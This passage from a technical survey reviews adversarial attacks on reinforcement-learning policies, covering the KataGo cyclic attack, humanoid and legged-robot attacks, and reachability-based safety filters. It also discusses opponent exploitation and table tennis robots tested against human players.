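3. Measure that opponent's win rate in new games, because the best of several training runs usually owes something to luck.
4. Retrain the victim against a mixture of the new opponent and ordinary ones.
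5. Freeze the victim again and attack it with a freshly trained opponent.

Freezing the victim's policy turns the game into an ordinary MDP for the attacker, who can then train with standard reinforcement learning and doesn't need a copy of the victim's network. This setup is also realistic because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, engineers usually validate the model in a safety-critical system and then stop changing it.

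The last step is necessary because retraining may protect the victim only against the opponent it has just met. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* with a simulated four-legged robot. Their first attacker could push the robot forward, backward and to one side, and learned to knock it over. They retrained the robot against those pushes, then trained a new attacker that could push to both sides. The robot fell again, mostly from pushes in the new direction.

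### Successful and failed attacks

A successful attack gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, e(π). If ν̂ is the trained attacker, the victim can do no better against a best response than it does against ν̂, so

$$e(\pi)\;\ge\;v^{*}-V(\pi,\hat\nu).$$

Suppose two players take each color equally often in a board game without draws. The game is then symmetric, so its value is a win rate of 50 percent. If an attacker beats a program in 97 percent of games, the program's exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

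A failed attack doesn't put an upper bound on how often other attackers could beat the policy. If an attacker loses 1,000 games in a row, its true win rate is probably below 0.3 percent, but a different attacker might win every game. Training can also look hopeless shortly before it succeeds. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on the Go program KataGo that made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor) before it abruptly found a winning strategy. A team with a smaller budget would have stopped before then and reported that KataGo had withstood the attack.

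Random tests can miss weaknesses that a learned attacker finds. Shi and colleagues pushed their simulated robot in four standard ways, including random pushes and short impacts, and saw no falls in 1,000 trials. A learned attacker with the same force limit made the robot fall every time. The researchers also had 100 volunteers with a background in robotics attack the robot with joysticks for five minutes each, and only three made it fall. The quickest of those three needed 4 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds for a learned attacker under similar limits.

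Since the bound depends on the attacker's skill, better attack methods improve it. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, train a second network to imitate the victim and use its predictions to guide the attacker. They report that their attackers won or tied more often than those from earlier methods, and that retraining a victim against these new attackers also made it more resistant to attackers trained in other ways.

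### Simulated humanoids

Gleave and colleagues attacked the policies that Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play for sumo, penalty kicks and a blocking game. The victim policies had trained for between 680 million and 1.36 billion steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent as many as its victim, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In the blocking game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 percent of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86 percent. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

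The adversarial blocker had found particular positions that made the runner fall. To test whether any unfamiliar opponent on the ground would have the same effect, the researchers tried a blocker that moved at random and one that went limp. Each won less than 1 percent of games, so unfamiliarity alone was not enough to make the runner fall.

The researchers then hid the opponent's position from the runner by replacing the inputs that describe it with fixed values from a typical start. They left the rest of the policy unchanged. The table gives the runner's win rates.

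| | Normal blocker | Adversarial blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees its opponent | 53% | 14% |
| Runner is blinded | 22% | 99% |

The runner won almost every game when it was blinded to the adversarial blocker, so the blocker was not winning by physically getting in the way. When the runner could see the blocker, it failed because of how its network responded to the numbers describing the blocker's body. This is an observation attack that requires no sensor tampering, because the attacker changes what the victim observes just by moving.

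Blinding the runner to its opponent is a poor defense on its own because the runner needs to see a normal blocker to get past it. Blinding it in a random third of games works better against these two blockers, and the runner would win 42 to 43 percent of games against either one. A new attacker trained against this mixed policy could still lower that figure.

The runner's drop from 53 percent to 14 does not measure its exploitability exactly, because the roles differ and nobody knows the value of the game, v\* (expressed as the runner's win rate). The runner's exploitability is at least v\* − 0.14, and the normal blocker's is at least 0.53 − v\*, since the runner beats it in 53 percent of games. These bounds add up to 0.39 whatever v\* is, so the runner and the normal blocker were far from an equilibrium.

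The attack was less effective in sumo, where a wrestler that falls loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the center of the ring, and one victim fell over in 88 percent of games as it tried to tackle it. The adversary won 62 and 45 percent of games against two other victims, less than ordinary trained opponents did. It did much worse when both wrestlers had four-legged "ant" bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when its opponent controls more of the victim's inputs, and a humanoid opponent contributes 24 joint positions compared with 15 for an ant. But ants are also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

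Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10 percent. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. One trained against both did better, though the normal blocker's win rate still rose by about nine percentage points. The researchers then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first attacker had. The new attackers won by lying down where the runner would trip over them, so the retraining seems to have removed the original weakness but left a more ordinary one.

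### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The humanoid policies were not very skilled, so stronger ones might have had fewer weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by self-play and plays far better than any human.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead before each move. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the search examines. More visits make KataGo stronger, so an attacker's win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many visits the victim used. The attackers in these experiments used 600 visits per move. They could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but could not see the weights.

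The first attack exploited a technicality in the scoring rules by tricking KataGo into passing while they still favored the attacker. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

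They repeated the attack against the patched program and found a different weakness. The new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. This *cyclic attack* needed about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute. It also worked with the patch switched off, and these are its results against the unpatched program:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
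|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, so extra search is not a practical defense in ordinary play. During these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before.

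The attacker loses to amateurs, but its strategy is simple enough for a person to use. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90 percent of the time without computer assistance. The attacker did not transfer as well to other programs, winning 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Human players have since beaten both with cyclic attacks.

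### Three defenses for Go

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the defended program, and its win rate recovered to 47 percent at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defense and two others. The table gives the attackers' win rates and the search the victim used. The last column compares the computing power used to train the attacker, and any earlier attacker it started from, with that used to train the victim.

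| Defense | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
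| Nine rounds of retraining | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | New attacker | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Same | 4,096 | 4% | Under 5% |
| Different network design | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The paper's introduction reports that retraining raised the cyclic attacker's win rate against the practice-positions defense from 0 to 92 percent, using 8 percent of the defense's compute. It doesn't give the search budget for the 92 percent figure, and the attacker's win rates are lower at 4,096 visits and above.

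The gift attack, a new discovery, led KataGo to give up two stones needlessly in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions kept it from recapturing. After the developer added positions from the gift attack and a cyclic attack to KataGo's training, the gift attacker's win rate fell from 91 percent to 0 at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's fell from 65 percent to 3 at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an earlier cyclic attacker against the May 2024 version, which produced the 75 and 56 percent in the table. This retraining took 293 GPU-days, about 0.7 percent of the 41,511 they estimate for training the victim. Anyone who already has the earlier attacker can therefore renew the attack with relatively little compute.

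The second defense, iterated adversarial training, repeats the test procedure over nine rounds. In each round, the team retrained KataGo with 18 percent of its games against the latest attacker and the rest in self-play, then retrained the attacker. The final version beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. To check whether the defense generalized, the team trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096. Another new attacker won 91 percent and 5 percent at the same visit counts.

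The defense therefore protected KataGo against the new attackers when KataGo searched more. But the attacker from the last round still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits, so the weakness remained. The defended program was also a weaker player, losing 66 percent of games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits.

Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to retrain KataGo and 5,114 to retrain the attackers. A defender who wants many more rounds needs a way to find attacks with less computing power, and the team recommends working on that.

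KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings, so the team trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, but it lost 78 percent of games to a retrained cyclic attacker even with 65,536 visits.

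The transformer was easier to attack than the 467 percent in the table suggests. The percentage is high because the transformer had trained for only 563 GPU-days and because most of the attacker's compute came from the original attack on KataGo. Retraining the attacker took about 409 GPU-days, and even without retraining, the original attacker won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program trained that way never meets an opponent that reasons differently. They suggest trying PSRO and other methods that train against a wider range of strategies.

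Apart from the gift attack, all the attacks in the table are cyclic. Discussing two of them in a comment on the forum post *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer says that a person who understands one cyclic attack can easily defend against the others, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately. The defenses show that engineers can protect a policy against a known attack with few resources, but that the policy may remain vulnerable to similar attacks.

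The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's developer began releasing stronger, larger networks that month. The team did not test them because its attack software would have needed more work, so the experiments do not show how vulnerable current versions are.

### Whether the results apply to robots

None of these experiments involved a physical robot, and there are good reasons to doubt that the humanoid attack would work on one. The simulator gave the runner exact values for its opponent's joints, while a real robot would have to estimate them from a camera. Errors in those estimates might defeat an attack that depends on precise positions. The attacker's robot would also have to reach those positions with real motors, so the attack, like the victim's policy, has to work despite model mismatch.

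A rival would also need a lot of practice. The humanoid attackers trained for 20 million steps, which would take days of continuous play against a physical victim. Realistically, a rival would need a copy of the policy and a good simulator. The victim's designers already have both, so they can find weaknesses more easily.

The Go experiments answer part of the objection. Go has no model mismatch, because the rules are the same in training and in a real match. KataGo lost anyway, so a perfect simulator would not protect a robot from opponent mismatch. The human expert's wins also show that an attack that is hard to find can be easy to carry out. A robot's opponent might need to discover only one such attack, as when table tennis players learned to hit underspin.

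### Attacks on legged robots

Shi and colleagues tested whether an attack found in simulation works on hardware. They attacked a walking policy that a team had used on the four-legged robot ANYmal to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves. The attack network could alter the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees and change its velocity commands by up to 0.5 meters per second. In simulation, it could also apply forces of up to 15 newtons to the robot's feet.

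The team wanted errors that could happen in practice, so it limited how quickly the attack could change and trained the network to produce smooth signals. The 3-degree limit is also realistic, since the robot's orientation estimate was sometimes off by almost 3 degrees while it walked on a flat indoor floor.

To compare simulation with hardware, the researchers used only false orientations and commands, because they could not reproduce the simulated pushes precisely. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, the attack destabilized the policy both in simulation and on the real ANYmal, where the team stopped the test just before the robot fell. When they reduced the errors to at most 2 degrees, the attack failed in both. This agreement is good evidence that the weakness was not an artifact of the simulator. However, the comparison covered only one robot on flat ground and does not provide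 a success rate.

No single kind of attack made the robot fall in simulation within these limits, but any two kinds together did. A test that varies only sensor errors or only pushes can therefore miss the failure. An attacker rewarded with the negative of the robot's walking reward made it walk badly but not fall. To cause falls, the researchers had to reward the attacker for them directly, with smaller rewards for tilting, shaking and overloading the motors.

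They then retrained the policy in simulation, with a 5 percent chance that the attacker would replace the random disturbances. New attackers failed against it even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and they failed on the real robot while an operator was also pushing it. The average speed error changed by less than 0.01 meters per second on each of four terrains. This is a much better result than in Go, perhaps because an attacker limited to a few bounded errors has fewer options than one with a whole board to play on. A different attacker might still succeed within the same limits.

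A later study found that camera attacks can also transfer. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) designed surface patterns for cubes and cylinders in simulation under varied lighting, then placed the printed objects near a real robot that acts on camera images. The objects misled the robot's policy, though slightly less than in simulation because of differences in lighting, shadows and print quality.

Neither of these attacks came from an opposing robot. The ANYmal attack changed the robot's readings and commands from inside the system, and the other used printed objects. Zhang and colleagues trained the Unitree G1 against a learned attacker, but their hardware tests measured how well the robot walked and danced afterward, not whether the attack worked on the real machine. The closest hardware evidence about the effect of an opponent's body is from drone racing, where an erratic rival that had not been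 trained to attack caused a policy to crash.

### Attacks through a neutral party

An attacker may not need to take part in the game. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders to make other agents fail. In traffic, for example, a bystander is a car that shares the road with the victim but has no task involving it.

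The bystanders don't know the victim's reward, so the researchers rewarded them for damage to the victim and delays to its task. Each bystander also sees only part of the scene, so a network with memory estimates its reward from what the bystander has seen so far. The researchers report that the attack reduced the victims' win rates by 87 to 96 percent on four maps of the video game StarCraft II, by 80 percent in simulated highway driving and by 40 percent at a simulated intersection.

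All of these tests took place in simulation. The driving figures also need careful interpretation, because any car can keep another from its destination by crashing into it. Such a test is more informative if the bystander has to obey traffic rules. Even with that restriction, a team that attacks its policy only through the official opponent would miss weaknesses that a spectator's drone or a passing car could expose.

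### Provable defenses

Repeatedly attacking and retraining a policy resembles the double oracle method. However, that method's guarantee requires exact best responses, so the guarantee does not apply to the defenses tested on humanoids or KataGo.

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) proposes a more general model of these attacks and a provable defense. Like the guarantees for robust MDPs, its proof covers only what the designer has modeled, so the designer still has to test for weaknesses outside the model.

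## Protecting the policy while it runs

An opponent may find a weakness that testing missed. Engineers can limit the damage with a *safety filter*, a separate program that checks each action the policy proposes and overrides it if an opponent could otherwise force a fall or a collision. A robot can also adapt to its opponent during play, but the opponent can then exploit the way it adapts.

### How a safety filter works

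A safety filter has a monitor and a fallback policy. Before the robot acts, the monitor checks whether the fallback could still prevent a failure after the proposed action, whatever the opponent did. If it could, the robot takes the action; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

Suppose a robot is moving toward the edge of a platform at 3 meters per second, and its fallback is to brake at 4 meters per second squared. An opponent pushing the robot toward the edge cancels part of the braking.

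| Acceleration from the opponent's push (m/s²) | Braking that remains (m/s²) | Distance needed to stop (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.25 |

A filter designed for a push of 1 starts braking 1.5 meters from the edge. If the real push is 2, the robot goes over the edge at 1.7 meters per second. A filter designed for 2 would have kept the robot from going over, but it brakes 75 centimeters earlier in every match, even when nobody pushes.

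Errors in the model of the robot have the same effect. If the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, stopping against a push of 1 takes 1.9 meters, so a filter that allows 1.5 meters for stopping fails against the push it was designed for.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* extends this calculation to robots with more complicated motion. It is another form of the game against nature, in which a controller must avoid failure under the worst allowed disturbance. The disturbance can include an opponent's pushes and simulator errors.

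The designer first chooses a margin g(x) that is negative when the robot has failed, such as its distance from the edge. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have, starting from state x, if both sides play as well as possible. It satisfies the Isaacs equation,

$$V(x)=\min\Big\{g(x),\;\max_{u}\min_{d}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\},$$

where u is the controller's action, d is the disturbance and f gives the next state. As Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, point out, this order of max and min lets the disturbance react to each action.

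The *safe set* contains every state where V(x) is at least zero. In the braking example with a push of up to 1, a robot 1.2 meters from the edge has a margin of 1.2 but a value of −0.3. It is still on the platform, but the worst push will carry it 30 centimeters past the edge.

The simplest filter intervenes only when the proposed action could take the robot out of the safe set:

$$u=\begin{cases}u_{\text{task}} & \text{if }\min_{d}V\big(f(x,u_{\text{task}},d)\big)\ge 0,\\ u_{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

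The fallback can move the robot from any safe state to another safe state, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there as long as V is exact and the real disturbance stays within its limits.

The usual way to compute V is to divide the range of each state variable into steps and solve the equation at every point of the resulting grid. This works for up to about five or six variables. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) used about 91 million grid cells for a race car with five variables, or roughly 39 values per variable. A four-legged robot has 36 variables, so a grid with the same spacing would have about 10⁵⁷ cells.

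### ISAACS

Hsu and colleagues replaced the grid with three neural networks: a fallback policy, a disturbance policy, and a critic that estimates V. Training resembles robust adversarial training, but each run is scored by its smallest margin instead of its total reward:

1. Choose a starting state and a disturbance policy from a leaderboard of strong earlier ones.
2. Run the fallback against that disturbance in the simulator and record the margins.
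3. Adjust the critic to fit the Isaacs equation, the disturbance to lower the critic's estimate, and the fallback to raise it. The disturbance gets more updates, so it can respond to the current fallback.
4. From time to time, play the stored policies against one another and drop the worst on each side.

The team then compared three monitors on the simulated race car. The first uses the sign of the critic's estimate. The second simulates one match between the fallback and the learned disturbance. The third simulates the fallback's path and calculates a region around it that contains every position the disturbance could push the car to. It rejects the proposed action if that region touches an obstacle.

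| Monitor | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| Sign of the critic's estimate | 94% |
| One simulated match | 99% |
| Region covering every disturbance | 100% |

The attacker in these tests was the worst-case disturbance from the grid solution. The learned fallback could survive from all 395 starting states, so the percentages mainly measure the monitors. In a separate test, the fallback failed from 10.4 percent of the states that the grid solution classed as safe.

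### Which guarantees survive learning

The guarantee for an exact V does not hold for a neural network that approximates it. If the critic gives a positive value to an unsafe state, the filter can let the robot enter it. Raising the filter's threshold from zero to a small positive value brought the critic-based filter to 100 percent in the race car tests, but the team had to tune that threshold by hand, and no theorem shows that it is large enough.

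Simulating a match has a different weakness, which is that dangerous actions look safe when the learned disturbance attacks poorly. The simulated match wrongly predicted safety in 12 percent of the states where the fallback failed against the true worst case.

The third monitor keeps a safety guarantee because it checks every disturbance within the limits. If the fallback network is poor, the monitor rejects more actions, but it does not approve an unsafe one. Hsu and colleagues prove that once an action passes an H-step lookahead check, the robot can stay safe for at least H + 1 steps. The guarantee lasts indefinitely if the fallback also brings the robot to a state where it can remain safe, such as a standstill.

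The proof still depends on correct equations of motion, correct limits on the disturbance, and a limit on the error from approximating curved motion with straight lines. In the experiments, the team allowed for this error by enlarging the disturbance limits by 5 percent, so the theorem covers those tests only if 5 percent was enough.

This monitor is also cautious. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the monitor overrode the policy about five times as often as an ideal filter would have.

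### Gameplay filters on walking robots

Nguyen and colleagues developed the simulated-match approach for four-legged robots. While the robot walks, the filter repeatedly simulates it taking the proposed action and then following the fallback, with a learned adversary pushing it throughout. The filter allows the action only if the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling. It requires a stable stance because a robot that is still upright when the simulation ends could fall just afterward.

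One simulated match needs little enough computation to run on the robot with all 36 variables. The team trained the filter for pushes of up to 50 newtons on flat ground. They then pulled a Ghost Robotics S40 with a rope as it walked, and tested it on irregular terrain not included in the training.

| Filter on the S40 | Runs without a fall, with tugs | Runs without a fall, irregular terrain |
|---|---|---|
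| Gameplay filter | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Critic-based filter | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| None | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

With the gameplay filter, the robot fell three times, each time under a pull of more than 52 newtons, just above the design limit. With the critic-based filter, it fell under a pull of 40 newtons. But the protection slowed the robot, which took about 2.5 times as long to reach the goal on irregular terrain as it did in successful runs without a filter.

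A second robot, the Unitree Go2, stayed up in 8 of 10 runs with the gameplay filter and in none without it. With the manufacturer's walking controller, it stayed up in 7 of 10, so this test does not show that the filter is better than a good conventional controller. The researchers also caution that they could not repeat exactly the same tugs for each method.

The results were less encouraging in simulation, where the team trained a new adversary to defeat the gameplay filter. The robot survived only 3 percent of 1,000 games against this adversary, compared with 84 to 89 percent under random forces. The adversary inside the filter was therefore far from the worst case, and people tugging on a rope had missed the attacks that the new adversary used. Nguyen and colleagues warn against relying on the filter alone where a failure would be catastrophic.

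All these filters also depend on the robot's sensors. If an opponent can make the robot misjudge its position by 20 centimeters, the filter in the braking example has to start braking 20 centimeters earlier. A larger error could lead the filter to approve an action that causes a crash.

### Later filters

*MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later made the training more reliable. It proves that its version converges to a solution where no small change to the fallback would help once the disturbance has responded. The result is local, so a very different attack might still succeed.

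Other researchers have changed how the filter intervenes. A filter that switches to the fallback at the last moment can make a robot jerk or stall. Oh and colleagues instead choose the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$\min_{d}V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\;\ge\;\beta\big(V(x)\big).$$

Here β limits how quickly the robot may use up its safety margin. If β(V) is 0.9V, a robot whose V is 1 meter can lose at most 10 centimeters of it in the next step, so it begins to slow down early. In 50 trials on a simulated quadruped under adversarial pushes, the robot stayed safe in every trial with this filter, in 38 percent with a switching filter, and in 16 percent with no filter. Both filters would have been safe with an exact V, but errors in the learned V probably hurt the switching filter more because it left less room to recover.

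A filter can also fail because its definition of success is incomplete. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a Go2 robot had to jump across a 25-centimeter gap. A filter that required only a safe arrival often got the robot to the far side, but the robot could then fall while landing. Also requiring the robot to stay safe after it arrived raised the success rate significantly.

In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng and Sahin (2026) report accurate learned values on test problems with up to 80 variables. Their filter also transferred to a physical radio-controlled car and avoided collisions in real time. For robots that predict their surroundings with a learned model, *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) sets the disturbance limits from data, so the designer doesn't have to guess them.

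### Training the policy with its filter

A safety filter can make a competitive robot easier to beat, because an opponent who knows that the robot backs away from collisions can walk straight at it and gain ground. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Turning Safety into Competence* by keeping the filter on during training, so the policy learns tactics that work with it.

A proof by contradiction shows that a perfect filter need not make the policy exploitable by opponents who also play safely. Suppose two filtered policies are in equilibrium, but one player could gain by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter never changes a safe action, so the switch would also help in the filtered game, and the original pair could not have been an equilibrium. The proof does not cover imperfect filters or opponents who play unsafely.

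The researchers tested the method in a game between two Go2 robots on a field 5.2 meters long. Each robot tries to reach the other's end first, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In simulation, the policy trained with the filter won 76.5 percent of its games against eight alternatives, whose win rates ranged from 37 to 56 percent. It committed no violation in 90 percent of games.

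Adding the same filter to four of the alternatives only after training made them safer but changed their win rates by less than 8 percentage points. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training cut the strongest alternative's win rate from 68 to 46 percent. That policy had not learned to work with a filter that kept overriding it.

Wu and colleagues also report that their policy was the least exploitable of those compared. The strongest opponent they tried beat it by 11 percentage points (win rate minus loss rate), while the alternatives lost by 54 to 75 points. But all the opponents came from the methods under comparison. Nobody trained a new attacker against the finished policy, so 11 points is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

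One Go2 played against a person in the hardware tests, with ten trials in each role. The best alternative ended a training episode whenever the robot broke a safety rule.

| | With the filter in training | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Robot attacks and scores | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Attacks without a violation | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Robot defends until time runs out | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Defends without a violation | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

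The differences all favor the new method, but they are small given only ten trials per role. The person moved faster on average against the new policy, which suggests that its better results were not due to weaker opposition.

### Adapting to the opponent

A robot that avoids crashing can still lose. To win more often, it can model its opponent from the moves it has seen and play a best response to that model. This is similar to adapting to weak motors, except that an opponent can choose its moves to mislead the robot.

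Suppose the striker in the penalty kick example shoots right 70 percent of the time. A goalkeeper that notices can dive right every time and save 70 percent of shots instead of 50. But the striker may be setting a trap. Favoring the right doesn't lower the striker's scoring rate while the keeper dives each way equally often. Once the keeper always dives right, the striker can shoot left and score every time until the keeper notices.

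The keeper can reduce this risk by adapting only partly:

| How often the keeper dives right | Saves if the habit is real | Saves in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 40% |
| 75% | 60% | 25% |
| 100% | 70% | 0% |

A method called *restricted Nash response* chooses among such options. As *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) explains, it assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays a best response to the robot:

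$$\max_{\pi}\Big[p\,V(\pi,\hat\nu)+(1-p)\min_{\nu}V(\pi,\nu)\Big],$$

where ν̂ is the modeled opponent. This is equivalent to playing the best response to the model that keeps the worst-case loss within some limit. In the penalty kick, each extra point of saves against the modeled striker costs 2.5 points in the worst case, so the keeper should ignore the habit unless p is above about 71 percent.

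*Safe opponent exploitation* is stricter. It requires the player to secure at least the value of the game in expectation, whatever the opponent does. In the penalty kick, this requirement rules out adapting at all, because only an even mixture secures 50 percent.

Adapting becomes possible when the opponent makes outright mistakes. Suppose the striker sometimes shoots so weakly that the keeper saves the ball whichever way it dives. Each weak shot gives the keeper half a save more than the value of the game. The keeper can risk that half save by committing fully to one side on the next shot. If the striker anticipates this and scores, the keeper has still saved one of the two shots. According to *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), Ganzfried and Sandholm in 2015 studied strategies of this general kind, which use the history of the match to set an explicit safety allowance.

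These methods come from poker and similar games, and they are hard to apply to robots. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, note that the earlier algorithms worked on small games where players usually know the equilibria in advance. For larger games, Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the approximate strategy the player already has, but a robot's designer usually doesn't know that payoff either.

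### Deception that targets the filter

Adapting the filter is riskier than adapting tactics. Suppose the filter in the braking example initially allows for pushes of 2, then lowers that allowance to 1 after an opponent has pushed gently for several minutes. The robot now starts braking at 1.5 meters instead of 2.25, and one hard push sends it over the edge.

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes the robot's learning algorithm in the safety calculation. The state then includes what the robot currently believes about its opponent as well as where everything is. In the braking example, the calculation would treat a run of gentle pushes followed by a hard one as a single attack. The extra variables make a grid even less practical, so the paper uses adversarial reinforcement learning, which again gives an approximate answer.

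A simpler precaution is to let only the tactics adapt and base the filter's limits on the hardest push the opponent can physically make. The robot loses some speed against gentle opponents, but an opponent can't reduce the safety margin by behaving well.

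## Results on real hardware against live opponents

A match against a person or a rival robot tests both the simulator's physics and the choice of training opponents. Most published matches are in table tennis and drone racing. Some policies were trained only on recorded shots or an empty track, and others against another policy.

### Google DeepMind's table tennis robot

D'Ambrosio and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained their robot to return one ball at a time. Each simulated episode started with an incoming shot and ended with the robot's return, so training never included an opponent's reply. The team began with about 2,600 rally balls hit by people, mostly during 40 minutes of play between humans, and trained policies in simulation to return them. It then invited people to play against the robot and added their shots to the set. After seven rounds over three months, with more than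 50 opponents, the set held about 14,200 rally balls.

This procedure trains the robot on real opponents' shots without simulating the opponents. As the robot improves, people have to hit more difficult shots to beat it, and the next round of training includes those shots. The robot was still improving after the seventh round. But each round can prepare the robot only for shots that somebody has already tried.

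For transfer, the team measured the properties of each joint and modeled the paddle's rubber as a set of springs and dampers. No single setting for the rubber reproduced the bounce of both topspin and underspin balls, so the simulator switched settings according to the spin of the incoming ball. A small extra network also adjusted some policies' actions for strong topspin. During matches, the robot reset after every shot so that each ball looked like the start of a new training episode.

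The finished robot had 17 policies for different strokes. Each time the opponent hit the ball, a controller picked one of them using handwritten rules, such as aiming at the opponent's weaker side, and a preference score for each stroke, which it updated after every ball. The robot therefore adapted to its opponent by changing which strokes it used, without changing how it played each one.

Each of the 29 opponents played three games against the robot, which none of them had faced before. The robot beat every beginner, won 55 percent of its matches against intermediate players, and lost to everyone above that level. It won 72 percent of points against beginners, 50 percent against intermediate players and 34 percent against the stronger groups. The robot could not serve, so the human always served, and under the modified rules nobody could win or lose a point on the serve itself.

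The robot won the first game against every beginner and intermediate player, did worse in the second, and recovered somewhat in the third. D'Ambrosio and colleagues suggest that people found the robot's weaknesses after a game of getting used to it, and that the robot had adapted to the players by the third game. Three games per player are too few to separate the robot's adaptation from changes in how people approached the match.

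The robot's clearest weakness was underspin. It returned only half of the balls with moderate underspin and almost none with heavy underspin, compared with 60 percent of balls with strong topspin. Players who mentioned underspin when describing their tactics in the second and third games were more likely to have won. They were also better players in general, so the tactic may not fully explain their success.

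### Ace

Sony AI's robot Ace can measure the ball's spin directly, according to AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026). It can also react to shots that change course unexpectedly, such as balls that bounce off the net, according to Nature Asia.

Sony AI has described Ace's training opponents in two ways. *Inside Project Ace* presents the robot as improving by playing against itself in simulation. Sony AI's more specific account from June 2026 describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning to return shots from a collection. By 2026 the collection included shots from the matches in the *Nature* paper and from later sessions with professionals. The account does not mention a simulated opponent that chooses its shots to win. On this description, Ace was trained similarly to the DeepMind robot, on shots supplied by people.

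Ace's tactics during a rally are also simple, at least as Sony AI describes them. The policy can perform nine skills, one for each combination of three directions and three kinds of spin. The robot samples from these during a match to be less predictable. Sony AI doesn't mention calculating an equilibrium to set the sampling probabilities.

The *Nature* paper covers matches from April 2025. *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (Walia, 2026) reports that Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had more than ten years of experience and trained for 20 hours a week on average. It lost both matches against players from Japan's professional leagues but won one game. In December 2025, it won one of two matches against professionals, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*.

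Sony AI then published the scores of 24 best-of-three matches that Ace played against eight professionals between February and April 2026. The table shows how many Ace won.

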